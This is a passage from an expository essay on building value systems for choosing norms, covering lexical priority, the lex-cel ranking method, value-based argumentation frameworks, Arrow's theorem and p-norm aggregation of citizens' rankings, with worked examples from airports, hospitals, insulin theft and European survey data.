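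For the decisions that remain, Danielson describes how to calculate the percentage of possible weightings under which each is best. These percentages again depend on how the possible weightings are distributed. The table gives them for both ways of inventing weights described above, with civility weighted above timeliness.

| Decision | Civility's share of the total weight | Weightings in favour, point division | Weightings in favour, separate scoring |
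|---|---|---|---|
| No norm | 50% to 56% | 11% | 20% |
| Narrow obligation | 56% to 83% | 56% | 60% |
| Broad obligation | 83% to 100% | 33% | 20% |

The narrow obligation leads either way, but a third or more of the possible weightings favour something else. Danielson also discusses another measure, the smallest change in the weights that would alter the decision. The 2023 formula gives civility 67% of the weight, 11 percentage points from the nearest threshold. The centroid method gives it 75%, only 8 points from the threshold at which the decision switches to the broad obligation.

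To choose between the two obligations, a regulator doesn't need an exact weight, only whether civility weighs more than five times as much as timeliness. The builder can ask about that with a different case. Suppose a rule held every train until passengers had cleared their litter, which harms timeliness fully and promotes civility by 0.2. If the regulator would accept that rule, w is above 5 and the broad obligation is the better choice. If the regulator would refuse it, the broad obligation is ruled out, and a similar question about a rule that promotes civility by 0.8 and timeliness by −1 would decide between the narrow obligation and no norm.

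## Deciding from a ranking without weights

A regulator who doesn't trust any set of weights can try to decide from the order of the values alone. This requires less information, but the result depends more on how the method handles ties and gaps.

### Strict priority

The simplest method is strict priority, in which a value counts only if the options are tied on every more important value. Philosophers call this lexical priority because dictionaries order words the same way, comparing second letters only when the first letters match.

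In *A Theory of Justice*, John Rawls (1999) ranks a principle of equal basic liberties above a principle about economic and social inequalities. In his version, a principle counts only once every principle ranked above it has been fully met or doesn't apply. The higher principles must therefore be ones that a society can fully meet. Rawls supposes that equal liberty is such a principle. If a principle required society to maximise total happiness, no principle ranked below it would ever count, because there is always more happiness to produce.

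Most values in a value system are open-ended in the same way. In the garbage example, with civility above timeliness, strict priority selects the obligation to clean up all the garbage one can see, because it does slightly more for civility than the narrower obligation. Strict priority ignores the greater harm to timeliness, and would do so even if the difference in civility were 0.0001. *On Graphical Modeling of Preference and Importance* (2011) notes that an option slightly better on the first criterion wins even if it does miserably on all the others, and calls such an ordering typically too strong.

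No fixed weight behaves like this when promotion can vary continuously. If civility weighed 1,000 times as much as timeliness, a gain of 0.0001 in civility would add only 0.1 to the score, so a loss of 0.5 in timeliness would outweigh it.

Rawls concedes that a lexical order seems to offend "our sense of moderation and good judgment" and in general can't be strictly correct, but he defends it as an approximation that may hold under special conditions. Taylor (2003), in *Rawls's Defense of the Priority of Liberty*, quotes Brian Barry, who called the priority of liberty "outlandishly extreme", and H.L.A. Hart, who called it "dogmatic".

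Taylor thinks the strict priority of liberty can be defended but finds the same mistake in two of Rawls's arguments for it. Rawls argues, for example, that equal liberties support citizens' self-respect, which he considers perhaps the most important good. That is a reason to give liberty great importance, but it doesn't explain why a society should refuse to accept a very small restriction on liberty, applied equally to everyone, in return for a large benefit of another kind. According to Taylor, justifying strict priority requires showing that people should not trade the interest liberty protects for any other interest, at any rate of exchange.

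Some interests may be like that. A believer who fears eternal punishment may be psychologically unable to obey a law against their form of worship, whatever they would gain by obeying. Taylor finds this argument much weaker for freedom of speech, since stable democracies differ considerably in how they restrict libel, obscenity and the advocacy of revolution.

A person who puts freedom above safety has therefore not endorsed strict priority. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher James Griffin distinguished two stronger relations. One value "trumps" another if any amount of it, however small, is worth more than any amount of the other. In the weaker relation, which Griffin called discontinuity, enough of one value outranks any amount of the other. A builder can test for trumping with an extreme case, such as asking whether the regulator would delay every passenger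 by one second to prevent a bombing. A regulator who would do so does not give freedom of movement strict priority over safety.

People seem to refuse all trade-offs mainly in moral matters. Fake Nous' *Here, I refute lexical priority theories in ethics* gives the example of philosophers who hold that one may not intentionally kill an innocent person even to save the rest of the world. Cooter (1989) sides with Rawls in the title of *Rawls's Lexical Orderings are Good Economics* but acknowledges that studies of consumer demand have not found such preferences.

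Designers of artificial agents use strict orders too. *MoralityGym* (2026), a benchmark, ranks norms from strongest to weakest by giving each a different "force". In one scenario, a norm against causing personal harm has force 2 and a norm of minimising harm has force 1, so the first takes priority. Swapping the forces reverses the priority. *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (2026) discusses learning agents that serve an ordered list of values, including achieving their own goals. If achieving its goals always came last, such an agent would choose the most rational of the moral policies. Strict priority is easier to defend there because the lower value is self-interest, but self-interest can affect the choice only if the moral values leave several policies tied.

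### Ties and gaps under strict priority

Suppose freedom and safety tie at the top, and one norm does better on freedom while another does better on safety. Strict priority can't rank the two norms, because neither value comes first. The builder can add up how much each norm promotes the tied values, which requires a common scale for them, or leave the norms unordered. Under either approach, a norm that does better on one tied value and no worse on the other still ranks higher.

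For a partial order, the builder can list the values on which two options differ and cross out any that are less important than another value on the list. If one option is better on every remaining value, it wins in every total order that completes the partial order. Otherwise, the result depends on which completion is used.

The regulator ranks freedom above equality and has not compared safety with either. One norm is better than another for freedom and worse for equality, and the two are level on safety. Equality is crossed out because freedom outranks it, which leaves only freedom, so the first norm wins wherever safety would rank. If the second norm were even slightly better for safety, both freedom and safety would remain, with the first norm better for one and the second better for the other, and the regulator's judgements would not settle the choice.

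There can also be gaps in how options compare on a single value. For example, a regulator may be unable to say which of two norms serves freedom better. *Decision Making* (2010) stops the comparison there and leaves the two options unordered, even if one is better on every later criterion.

### Ranking norms with lex-cel

Under strict priority, lower-ranked values have more influence when promotion is measured coarsely, because more options then tie on the higher-ranked values. In 2020, Serramia and colleagues used the coarsest possible measure, recording only whether a norm promotes a value. Their method relies on lex-cel (short for lexicographic excellence), which Bernardi, Lucchetti and Moretti introduced in 2019 to rank individuals from a ranking of the groups they belong to.

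Suppose a coach ranks the pair Ana and Ben first and the pair Ana and Cleo second. Lex-cel counts how often each player appears in each tier of groups, starting at the top. Ana's profile is (1, 1), Ben's is (1, 0) and Cleo's is (0, 1). Lex-cel compares the first numbers and uses the second to break ties, so Ana comes first, Ben second and Cleo third. As *Aggregating Rankings of Coalitions to Rank Individuals* (2026) notes, lex-cel always gives a transitive result, while a rival method based on majorities may not.

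To apply lex-cel to norms, Serramia and colleagues treat all the norms that promote the same value as a group, so that ranking the values also ranks the groups. In the earlier example of two values and three norms, v₁ ≻ v₂, norm n₁ promotes v₁, and norms n₂ and n₃ promote v₂. The group {n₁} then ranks above the group {n₂, n₃}, and the profiles are

n₁: (1, 0),

n₂: (0, 1),

n₃: (0, 1).

This gives n₁ ≻ n₂ ~ n₃.

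Lex-cel needs a ranking of all eight sets of norms, but the values rank only two of them. The researchers put the other six in a shared bottom tier. This tier doesn't affect how lex-cel ranks the norms. Each norm belongs to exactly four of the eight sets, so two norms with the same counts in the higher tiers also have the same count in the bottom one.

Serramia and colleagues then turn the ranking of norms into a ranking of sets of norms, a step they call lifting. The method counts the norms each set contains from each tier and compares the counts in the same dictionary order, starting with the first tier. The table lists the non-empty sets from best to worst, with the second and third rows tied, and shows which remain possible if n₁ conflicts with n₂.

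| Norms enacted | From the first tier | From the second tier | Possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| n₁, n₂ and n₃ | 1 | 2 | No |
| n₁ and n₂ | 1 | 1 | No |
| n₁ and n₃ | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| n₁ | 1 | 0 | Yes |
| n₂ and n₃ | 0 | 2 | Yes |
| n₂ or n₃ alone | 0 | 1 | Yes |

The method chooses {n₁, n₃}. Lifting assumes that adding a norm always improves a set, so it works only if every candidate norm is beneficial. It also ranks one norm above any number of norms from lower tiers.

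That second property holds for tiers of norms, not tiers of values, and this can change the decision. Suppose freedom outranks comfort, and the regulator can enact either one norm that promotes both values or two norms that each promote only freedom. The first norm has the profile (1, 1) and the others each have (1, 0), so the first is alone in a higher tier and is preferred to the other two together. It is chosen because it also promotes comfort, even though the alternative contains more norms promoting freedom.

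### Free movement or safety at the border

The 2020 version of the airport example has seven candidate norms. One promotes free movement by letting everyone cross the border freely. The other six promote safety. Three of these require travellers to show an identity card, show a passport, or pass a security check. The other three require a customs form from everyone, from foreigners only, or from locals only. Free crossing conflicts with all six safety norms. One identity document and one version of the form rule are enough, so the regulator can enact at most three safety norms together.

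Suppose free movement ranks above safety. With weights of 2 and 1, three compatible safety norms beat free crossing by 3 to 2, which is the problem with added weights noted earlier. Under lex-cel, free crossing is the only norm in the top tier, so its counts of (1, 0) beat the safety norms' (0, 3) and the border opens.

Serramia and colleagues see this as a reason to prefer lex-cel, and it is one if the regulator meant that safety should never outweigh free movement. But the objection to strict priority also applies here, because under lex-cel a hundred safety norms could not outweigh one norm that made crossing the border slightly easier.

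The program that finds the best set does use numbers, but they add no judgement to the ranking. It gives each safety norm 1 and free crossing 7, one more than all six safety norms together. In general, a norm gets 1 plus the total for all the norms in lower tiers, so it outweighs them combined. The relevance function discussed above doesn't guarantee this priority, because it adds up tiers of values. The numbers let the program search for the best set without listing all 128 possibilities.

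If safety comes first, the method imposes three checks. The paper lists two best sets, which differ only in the document travellers must show. Both require the customs form from everyone. But the method's own rules give six best sets, because they count only whether a rule promotes safety, so a form required only of foreigners, or only of locals, counts the same as one required of everyone.

A tie puts all seven norms in one tier, where the largest set wins. The three checks then beat free crossing by 3 to 1 because the list contains more safety norms, the same result as if the regulator had put safety first. *Lexicographic Social Ranking on Monotonic Coalitional Rankings* (2026) describes an alternative to lex-cel that favours members of smaller groups. It would rank free crossing above the safety norms in this tie, because only one norm promotes free movement. The number of norms that happen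 to serve a value seems a poor reason for either result.

If the regulator hasn't compared free movement with safety, the builder can't apply lex-cel directly, but can apply it to each of the three possible completions of the ranking. Free crossing wins in one completion and the checks win in the other two, so both policies remain possible. If the regulator had ranked the two values as tied, only the checks would be possible.

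### Degrees of promotion and harm

The 2020 method also ignores the harm that norms do to values. *Building rankings encompassing multiple criteria to support qualitative decision-making* (Serramia, Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues, 2023) extends lex-cel to cover both harm and degrees of promotion. The regulator labels each norm's effect on each value, using terms such as "high promotion", "promotion", "neutral", "demotion" or "high demotion". For each tier of values, the method subtracts the number of values a norm strongly harms from the number it strongly promotes, then does the same for the weaker labels. It compares norms on higher tiers first, and within each tier it compares strong labels before weak ones.

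Their example concerns hospital admissions, with the right to life ranked above austerity.

| Norm | Right to life | Austerity | Profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admit everyone | High promotion | High demotion | (1, 0), (−1, 0) |
| Admit the young | Promotion | Demotion | (0, 1), (0, −1) |
| Refuse the elderly | High demotion | High promotion | (−1, 0), (1, 0) |
| Refuse everyone | High demotion | High promotion | (−1, 0), (1, 0) |

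The method discards any norm that doesn't beat an imaginary neutral norm, whose profile is all zeros. This removes both norms that refuse admission. The norm of admitting everyone ranks first and already covers the young, so the method enacts that norm alone. The 2020 method would instead admit the young and refuse the elderly, because each of those norms promotes one of the values and the 2020 method cannot record that refusing the elderly endangers their lives.

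Serramia and colleagues also compare the extension with the 2018 weights, fixing the random number at 0.5 so that the right to life counts twice as much as austerity. They estimate that admitting only the young promotes the right to life by 0.7 and harms austerity by 0.2, while admitting everyone promotes the first by 1 and harms the second by 1. Under the weighted method, admitting only the young scores higher, 0.6 to 0.5. But with the same estimates, admitting everyone would score higher if the right to life counted more than 8/3 times as much as austerity.

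Labels are easier to assign than numbers, but the method compares them just as strictly. Suppose five values tie. A norm that strongly promotes one of them and weakly harms the other four, with profile (1, −4), beats a norm that weakly promotes all five, with profile (0, 5). Serramia and colleagues intend this result because they want to prevent many weak effects from compensating for a strong one. They say such a hierarchy of labels suits some applications better than others. But a regulator who considers the five values equally important may well prefer the second norm.

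Labels of equal strength offset each other within a tier. If austerity tied with the right to life, the effects of each hospital norm would cancel out, leaving all four norms neutral, and the method would enact none of them. If the regulator hadn't compared the two values, the completions of the ranking would give answers ranging from admitting everyone to refusing everyone.

The method can also help with spending decisions. Serramia and colleagues take ten projects from Barcelona's 2021 participatory budget, in which about 4% of citizens took part, and imagine the city has 2.5 million euros to spend on them. Funding the projects with the most votes would pay for improvements to a park and a sports facility. If the public instead ranks green spaces first, followed by traffic calming, culture, mobility, monuments and sport, the method selects eight projects costing 2.215 million euros, including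 all four for green spaces but not the sports facility. With enough proposals for parks, green spaces would have taken the whole budget, which is the situation Rawls warned about.

### Arguments that attack each other

Sometimes people can state the arguments for and against a policy but can't say how far it promotes each value. Bench-Capon's *Value-Based Argumentation Frameworks* requires only a value for each argument and an order of the values. An attack fails only if the attacked argument's value is strictly more important than the attacker's. It therefore succeeds if the attacker's value is more important, if both arguments have the same value, or if their values are tied or haven't been compared.

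The next task is to find a position, a set of arguments that a person can hold together. Its arguments may not defeat one another, it must defeat every argument that defeats one of its members, and it should be as large as possible. One can often find a position by accepting every undefeated argument, rejecting the arguments these defeat, and repeating with those that remain.

Bench-Capon illustrates this with a case from legal philosophy. Hal, a diabetic, loses his insulin through no fault of his own. Before collapsing into a coma, he enters the house of Carla, another diabetic, while she is out and uses some of her insulin.

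| Argument | Value | Attacks |
|---|---|---|
| a: Hal may use another person's property to save his life | Life | d, f |
| b: Hal must compensate Carla by replacing the insulin | Property | a, e |
| c: Hal may take it even if he can't pay, since nobody should die of poverty | Life | b |
| d: Poverty is not a defence against theft | Property | c |
| e: Taking the insulin endangers Carla's life | Life | a |
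| f: Nobody should save their own life by endangering another's | Life | c |

If life ranks above property, b's attacks on a and e fail, and so does d's attack on c. Nothing else attacks e, so e stands and defeats a. With a defeated, d and f stand. Then f defeats c, which leaves b standing. The position is {b, d, e, f}.

If property ranks above life, the attacks by c on b and by a on d fail. So b stands and defeats a and e. Because a is defeated, d and f stand and defeat c, which gives {b, d, f}. Under either order, Hal may take the insulin only if he replaces it, and being poor does not excuse him.

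Every attack succeeds whether life and property are tied or left unranked. The only position is then {b, d, f}, so someone who can't rank the two values reaches the same conclusion about Hal as someone who ranks them equally.

Suppose Carla is a pharmacist who doesn't need insulin herself, so argument e disappears. If life comes first, the position becomes {a, c}, and Hal owes nothing. If property comes first, it becomes {b, d, f}, and he must replace the insulin. With a tie or a gap, both positions are possible, and the rule gives no way to choose between them.

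A total order settles such disputes because it breaks circles of attacks. In any circle with at least two values, an argument with a lower value attacks one with the highest value, and that attack fails. A ranking also breaks the circle unless all the values in it tie. No order helps if all the arguments in a circle have the same value. Bench-Capon regards such a circle as a paradox if it has an odd number of arguments and as a dilemma if it has an even number.

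A decisive answer is still only as good as the order that produced it. Someone who ranks life above property just to make the program finish has also decided that Hal owes the pharmacist nothing. Adding arguments may settle the matter better. Bench-Capon adds that other diabetics may rely on Carla's stock, that she may have plenty, and that Hal can't know whether she does. With these arguments, b, d and f are accepted again under both orders.

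The rule also has the main weakness of strict priority, because it does not account for how much is at stake. An argument about a one-in-a-billion risk of death is assigned the value of life, just as Hal's is, and no argument about property can defeat it if life ranks above property.

Recent papers keep the rule but differ in which orderings they allow. *From Contexts to Values* (2026) defines each audience as a strict total order, so ties and gaps can't arise. *Choosing the Lens* (2026) allows strict partial orders, under which two arguments' attacks on each other both succeed exactly when neither argument's value is preferred. It also describes a dispute in which every such order allows at least one of two opposing arguments to stand, whatever values the arguments are given. Someone who rejects both arguments must therefore have a reason that an order of values can't express.

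### Accepting an argument under every ordering

In the original case, b, d and f are objectively acceptable because they stand whichever value comes first. Bench-Capon calls an argument subjectively acceptable if it stands under some orders but not others, as e does. The orders may belong to different people or, as *Disagree and Commit* (2025) suggests, to different perspectives within one agent. *Aggregation in Value-Based Argumentation Frameworks* (2019) studies the separate task of merging such audiences into one.

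*Algorithms and Complexity Results for Persuasive Argumentation* gives an example with three values. A city development project raises two arguments about sustainability (s₁, s₂), two about the economy (e₁, e₂) and two about traffic (t₁, t₂). The attacks are

s₁ on e₂ and t₁,

s₂ on s₁,

e₁ on e₂,

e₂ on s₂,

t₂ on e₁.

Each argument stands under at least one of the six total orders, and t₁ and t₂ stand under all six. Nothing attacks t₂. Only s₁ attacks t₁, and s₁ stands only when traffic ranks first, the economy second and sustainability last. In that order, an argument about sustainability can't defeat one about traffic, so t₁ still stands.

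Yet t₁ does not stand if all three values tie. Every attack then succeeds, so t₂ defeats e₁. The remaining arguments s₁, e₂ and s₂ attack each other in a cycle, so none of them can stand. Since no argument that stands defeats s₁, t₁ is not defended against its attack and does not stand either. An argument can therefore be objectively acceptable and still fail for someone who considers the values equally important.

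Gaps need different treatment from ties. Suppose the regulator has judged only that sustainability matters more than traffic. No traffic argument attacks a sustainability argument, so this judgement stops no attacks, and applying the rule directly leaves only t₂ standing, as in the three-way tie. But there are five ways to rank the economy relative to the other two values, and s₂, t₁ and t₂ stand in all five completed rankings. Applying the rule directly to a partial order can therefore miss conclusions that the regulator's judgements support.

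The argument s₂ is not objectively acceptable, because it is rejected when traffic ranks first, the economy second and sustainability last. But it is accepted under every ranking that puts sustainability above traffic, wherever the economy comes. As Bench-Capon observes, people who disagree about the ranking of some values can still agree to accept arguments like this one.

Checking every order can take a long time. Deciding whether an argument stands under at least one total order is NP-complete, which means a computer can quickly check any proposed order, but no known method quickly finds one in all cases. Deciding whether it stands under every total order is co-NP-complete. A single order in which it falls shows that the answer is no, but finding that order may be just as hard. *Algorithms and Complexity Results for Persuasive Argumentation* calls checking all the orders of ten values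 impractical. A modern computer can do this for small cases, but 15 values have about 1.3 trillion orders.

How hard it is to decide whether an argument stands under some order, or under every order, depends on how many arguments share a value. If every argument has a different value, each one stands under some order, because its value can be ranked first. It stands under every order only if nothing attacks it. With at most two arguments per value, both questions are hard in general, contrary to an earlier conjecture by the computer scientist Paul Dunne. They become easy if the arguments also divide into two camps that attack only each other, as they might in a debate between two consistent sides. With three arguments per value, the questions can be hard even when the attacks form no cycles.

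## Combining many people's rankings into one for a society

A city council or a software developer often needs one value system for many people who rank the values differently. Someone first has to obtain each person's ranking from surveys or choices, and aggregation then combines these rankings into one. Most of the difficulties of aggregation already appear with three people and three values.

### The majority can go in a circle

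Suppose three citizens rank freedom, safety and equality as follows.

| Citizen | Ranking |
|---|---|
| Dana | freedom ≻ safety ≻ equality |
| Eric | safety ≻ equality ≻ freedom |
| Farah | equality ≻ freedom ≻ safety |

The obvious method is to compare the values two at a time and follow the majority. Dana and Farah put freedom above safety, Dana and Eric put safety above equality, and Eric and Farah put equality above freedom. The majority's preferences therefore form a cycle, although no individual citizen's do. This is Condorcet's paradox, named after the French mathematician who described it in 1785.

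Dropping the weakest judgement doesn't help here, because every majority is two to one. If three citizens each picked a strict order of three values at random, they would produce a cycle 5.6% of the time (12 of the 216 possible combinations). Cycles become more common as the number of values grows.

In *Aggregating Partially Ordered Preferences*, Pini, Rossi and colleagues describe a condition from Sen under which majority voting cannot produce a cycle. Among any three values, at least one must have a position (first, second or third) in which no citizen puts it. Dana, Eric and Farah violate this condition because each value comes first for one of them, second for another and third for the remaining one. If Farah instead held equality ≻ safety ≻ freedom, nobody would put safety last, and the majority would hold safety ≻ equality ≻ freedom.

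A builder can check whether survey data meet this condition but can't make them meet it. Holliday and Kelley (2021) point out in *Escaping Arrow's Theorem* that no constitution could sensibly reject everyone's votes for failing a mathematical test.

### Arrow's theorem

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that the problem is not peculiar to majority voting. His theorem concerns methods that turn every possible combination of individual rankings into a ranking for society. Suppose there are at least three values and a finite number of people, and the method meets two conditions:

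- Unanimity: if everyone puts v above w, so does society.
- Independence: society's comparison of v and w depends only on how each person compares those two values.

Then one person is a dictator. Whenever this person puts v above w, society does too, whatever anyone else thinks.

Both the individual rankings and society's may contain ties, and a dictator need not control how society ranks pairs the dictator considers tied. Pini and colleagues give the example of a method that, for each pair of values, consults people in a fixed order and follows the first one who doesn't consider the two tied. The first person in the order is a dictator, but the others can still decide pairs that person considers tied.

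*Arrow's Impossibility Theorem as a Generalisation of Condorcet's Paradox* (2025) restates the result in terms of cycles. Any method that compares every pair, meets the two conditions and has no dictator must produce a cycle for some combination of rankings. Only one step in the cycle has to be a strict preference, and the others can be ties.

An example from Holliday and Kelley shows why independence is so demanding, even though it looks like the most harmless condition. Suppose Dana, Eric and Farah all move equality to the bottom of their rankings without changing how they rank freedom against safety. Freedom now beats safety by two to one and there is no cycle, so it seems reasonable for society to put freedom first.

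With their original rankings, the vote between freedom and safety is also two to one. But a method that treats all citizens and all values alike can't put freedom above safety there, because it would also have to put safety above equality and equality above freedom, which is a cycle. Independence requires the same ranking of freedom and safety in both situations. So a method that satisfies independence, treats all citizens and values alike, and avoids cycles can never put freedom above safety on a vote of two to one, even when everyone ranks equality last.

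### What a looser social ordering buys

One response to Arrow's impossibility theorem is to stop requiring that society's preferences form a ranking. *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences* (2017) quotes the economists Blair and Pollak, who considered the transitivity of social preferences "probably the least defensible" of Arrow's conditions.

Allan Gibbard showed in 1969 that if society still compares every pair but only its strict preferences have to be transitive, an oligarchy replaces the dictator. Society puts v above w whenever all the oligarchy's members do. Each member also has a veto, so society can't put w above v if that member puts v above w.

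Majority voting among the three citizens shows how the oligarchy arises. A group is decisive if society puts v above w whenever all its members do. Under majority rule, any two of the three citizens are decisive. Dana and Farah put freedom above safety, and Dana and Eric put safety above equality, so transitivity requires society to put freedom above equality, even though only Dana does. Dana belongs to both groups, and by independence society would have to put freedom above equality whenever Dana did and the other two disagreed with Dana.

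If two groups are decisive, the people who belong to both must also be decisive. Further steps of the proof extend this to every pair of values. Repeating the argument produces smaller decisive groups until one lies inside all the others. This group is the oligarchy. *Computability of simple games* (2007) describes the extra condition needed for a full ranking, which is that however society is divided in two, one side must be decisive. In a finite society, this reduces the oligarchy to a single person.

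An oligarchy can include everyone. Society then ties any two values on which people disagree, so freedom, safety and equality all tie for Dana, Eric and Farah. The result isn't always a ranking. Suppose one member of a two-person society holds safety ≻ freedom ≻ equality and the other holds freedom ≻ equality ≻ safety. They agree only that freedom matters more than equality, so safety ties with both, but freedom still ranks above equality.

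Andreu Mas-Colell and Hugo Sonnenschein relaxed the requirement further in 1972 by banning only cycles of strict preference, which still leaves some value unbeaten. But they proved that someone must have a veto if there are at least four people and at least three values, and if one person changing their mind in favour of a value is enough to break a tie.

Holliday and Kelley report a related result by Blau and Deb that shows how large the veto problem is. It assumes that the method satisfies independence, treats all values alike, and never counts added support for a value against it. If society's strict preferences have no cycles, then whenever the people are divided into as many groups as there are values, at least one group has a veto when its members agree. For example, if there are ten values and 1,000 citizens are split into ten groups of 100, at least one of those groups has a veto.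 If the method also treats all citizens alike, every group of 100 has one, so society can put v above w only if fewer than 100 people rank w above v.

That threshold prevents cycles. Each citizen with a strict order must reject at least one step of any cycle, so 1,000 such citizens would raise at least 1,000 objections to a cycle through all ten values. But the threshold allows fewer than 100 objections to each of the ten steps, which keeps the total below 1,000. However, a society that needs more than 90% agreement to rank two values will leave most pairs tied.

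The remaining option is to let society's ordering have gaps. In 1984 John Weymark showed that the result is again an oligarchy if the ordering remains transitive. Under his unanimity rule, society considers v at least as important as w only if everyone does. For the society with two members, the rule gives freedom ≻ equality and leaves safety unrelated to both. A society's ordering can therefore have gaps even when every member has compared every pair.

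Pini and colleagues regard gaps as a useful way to record conflict, for example when half the people put v above w and the other half do the reverse. The unanimity rule has no dictator, but it gives everyone a veto. They also prove that, even when individuals can have gaps, at least one person must have a veto if the values at the top of society's ordering all tie with each other, or those at the bottom do.

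| What society's ordering must satisfy | Who gains special power |
|---|---|
| It is a ranking | A dictator |
| It compares every pair, and strict preference is transitive | An oligarchy |
| It compares every pair and has no strict cycle | At least one person with a veto, under the further conditions above |
| It is transitive but may have gaps | An oligarchy |

Universal vetoes are impractical for a city, though Holliday and Kelley say they may suit a small committee that values unanimity. Holliday and Kelley recommend weakening independence instead. In their model, society puts v above w if v's advantage over w exceeds a standard. The advantage depends only on how people compare v with w, but the standard may depend on the rest of their rankings. In both versions of the example, freedom's advantage over safety is one vote, which is enough to put freedom above safety when everyone puts equality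 last but not when the votes form a cycle. Several voting rules fit this model, including some that always produce a transitive ordering.

### The ranking closest to everyone's

Another way to give up independence is to choose the ranking that is closest overall to those of the citizens. Abia Alonso and colleagues write the general rule as

society's value system = the one that minimises (Σ dᵢᵖ)^(1/p), summing over the citizens i,

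where dᵢ is the distance between the proposed value system and citizen i's. With p = 1 the rule minimises the total distance. Larger values of p give more influence to the people furthest from the result, and in the limit, written p = ∞, only the largest distance counts. The literature calls p = 1 utilitarian and p = ∞ egalitarian.

A simple way to measure the distance between two rankings is to add 2 for every pair of values they put in opposite orders and 1 for every pair that is tied in only one of the rankings. There are 13 possible rankings of the three values. The table gives four of them, and each of the other nine has the same set of distances as one of the first three in the table.

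| Proposed ranking | Distance to Dana | Distance to Eric | Distance to Farah | Result for p = 1 | Result for p = 2 | Result for p = ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| freedom ≻ safety ≻ equality | 0 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 5.66 | 4 |
| freedom ~ safety, and both ≻ equality | 1 | 3 | 5 | 9 | 5.92 | 5 |
| freedom ≻ equality ≻ safety | 2 | 6 | 2 | 10 | 6.63 | 6 |
| freedom ~ safety ~ equality | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 | 5.20 | 3 |

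With p = 1, Dana's, Eric's and Farah's rankings share the best total, 8. Someone still has to pick one of the three, and the citizen whose ranking is picked gets everything they want. With p = 2 or p = ∞, the full tie is the single best answer. The switch happens at about p = 1.41.

A total order can't express this compromise. If society's ordering can't contain ties, the three citizens' own rankings remain the best candidates at every p, so the method always has to favour one citizen over the others. This is a good reason to aggregate into rankings even when every citizen has a total order.

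The tie needs a label to distinguish it from an ordinary tie, though, because none of the citizens believes the three values matter equally. A program that treated it as an ordinary tie would let a small improvement decide a choice on which the citizens firmly disagree.

### What the distance measures

Researchers have applied p to different quantities, and the choice of quantity can affect the result as much as the choice of p. *Towards Pluralistic Value Alignment* (Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues, 2022) represents each person's preference between two values as a number from 0 to 1, with 0.5 for a tie, and combines people's numbers separately for each pair of values. *Aggregating value systems for decision support* (Lera-Leri, Liscio and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar method for pairs but also applies p to the position of each value in people's rankings.

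In both cases, p = 1 gives the median of people's numbers, p = 2 gives the mean, and p = ∞ gives the midpoint between the highest and lowest. For freedom against safety, Dana, Eric and Farah have the numbers 1, 0 and 1, so the median is 1, the mean is 2/3 and the midpoint is 0.5. The other two majorities give the same figures, so combining pairs reproduces Condorcet's cycle at p = 1, p = 2 and every other finite p. Combining positions produces a full tie at every p, because each value has the positions 1, 2 and 3.

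| Quantity to which p applies | p = 1 | p = 2 | p = ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between whole rankings | Any one citizen's ranking | Full tie | Full tie |
| Preference within each pair | Cycle | Cycle | Full tie |
| Position of each value | Full tie | Full tie | Full tie |

The cycle could not arise in the 2022 study because it used only two values. A builder who combines people's pairwise rankings of three or more values should check the result for cycles before treating it as a value system.

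### Dutch citizens and European countries

Lera-Leri and colleagues tried the position-based method on 795 participants in the Dutch energy consultation described earlier, giving everyone equal weight. The table shows each value's position in society's ranking, where 1 is the most important.

| p | Cost-effectiveness | Nature and landscape | Leadership | Cooperation | Self-determination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
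| 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 2 | 2.14 | 2.53 | 2.90 | 2.90 | 2.91 |
| 10 | 2.74 | 2.89 | 2.99 | 3.00 | 2.99 |
| ∞ | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |

The researchers treat two values as tied if their positions differ by no more than 0.05. Cost-effectiveness and nature therefore tie for first place at p = 1, cost-effectiveness leads from p = 2 to p = 10, and all five values tie at p = ∞. Cost-effectiveness may lead partly because the method of estimating individual rankings favours it from the start.

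We can learn little about these citizens from the full tie at p = ∞. If one person ranks a value first and another ranks it fifth, its midpoint is 3, however the other 793 people rank it. In any large population, each value is likely to have someone who ranks it first and someone else who ranks it last. Moving from p = 1 to p = ∞ also brings the minority only a limited gain. It reduces the largest gap between a person's position for a value and society's from 3 places to 2, but raises the average gap by up to 8%.

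Lera-Leri and colleagues used European Values Study data from 34 countries and measured each country's preference between religion and permissiveness as in the earlier example. The table gives the combined preference from the 2024 paper, where a figure above 0.5 means religion ranks above permissiveness.

| Weight of each country | p = 1 | p = 2 | p = 3 | p = ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.504 | 0.535 | 0.548 | 0.580 |
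| By population | 0.444 | 0.495 | 0.521 | 0.580 |

If countries count by population, permissiveness ranks first at p = 1 and p = 2, largely because of Germany, France and Great Britain, and religion ranks first from p = 3. At p = ∞ the population weights have no effect, and the result is the midpoint between Georgia, where 94% called religion important, and the Czech Republic, where 22% did. The other 32 countries could change their views considerably without affecting this result, so "egalitarian" does not seem to describe it well.

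The figure of 0.504 is also weak support for ranking religion first. Religion ranks first in 17 of the countries and permissiveness in the other 17. Because the number of countries is even, the median can be any number between the middle two, Lithuania's 0.48 and Russia's 0.51. A figure between 0.48 and 0.5 would minimise the total distance just as well, but would put permissiveness first. With equal weights and p = 1, a tie would describe the evidence better than a strict preference for religion.

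Lera-Leri and colleagues advise decision-makers to plot how far each result lies from those for p = 1 and p = ∞ before choosing p. In the Dutch data, the result for a p of about 3 is halfway between them, and above 13 the ranking hardly differs from the one for p = ∞. For the European preferences, the halfway point is between 2 and 3, and the ranking hardly differs from the one for p = ∞ above 6. The same p can therefore mean different things in different surveys, so a legislature could not adopt one value in advance for all of them.

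Abia Alonso and colleagues suggest choosing p according to the purpose of the decision. They recommend p = 1 when participation is high and representative, and p = ∞ when a minority needs special protection, as when a city decides whether to replace stairs with ramps. For participatory budgets, in which residents vote on how to spend public money, they suggest a value in between, because wealthier residents are more likely to vote. Only about 6.5% of residents voted in the 2023 Paris budget.

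Raising p is an imprecise way to correct for low turnout, because it gives more influence to whoever is furthest from the result, and that may be a wealthy voter with eccentric priorities. Giving more weight to the answers of people from groups that voted less would address the bias directly, provided p is low enough for the weights to matter.

### Several agreements instead of one

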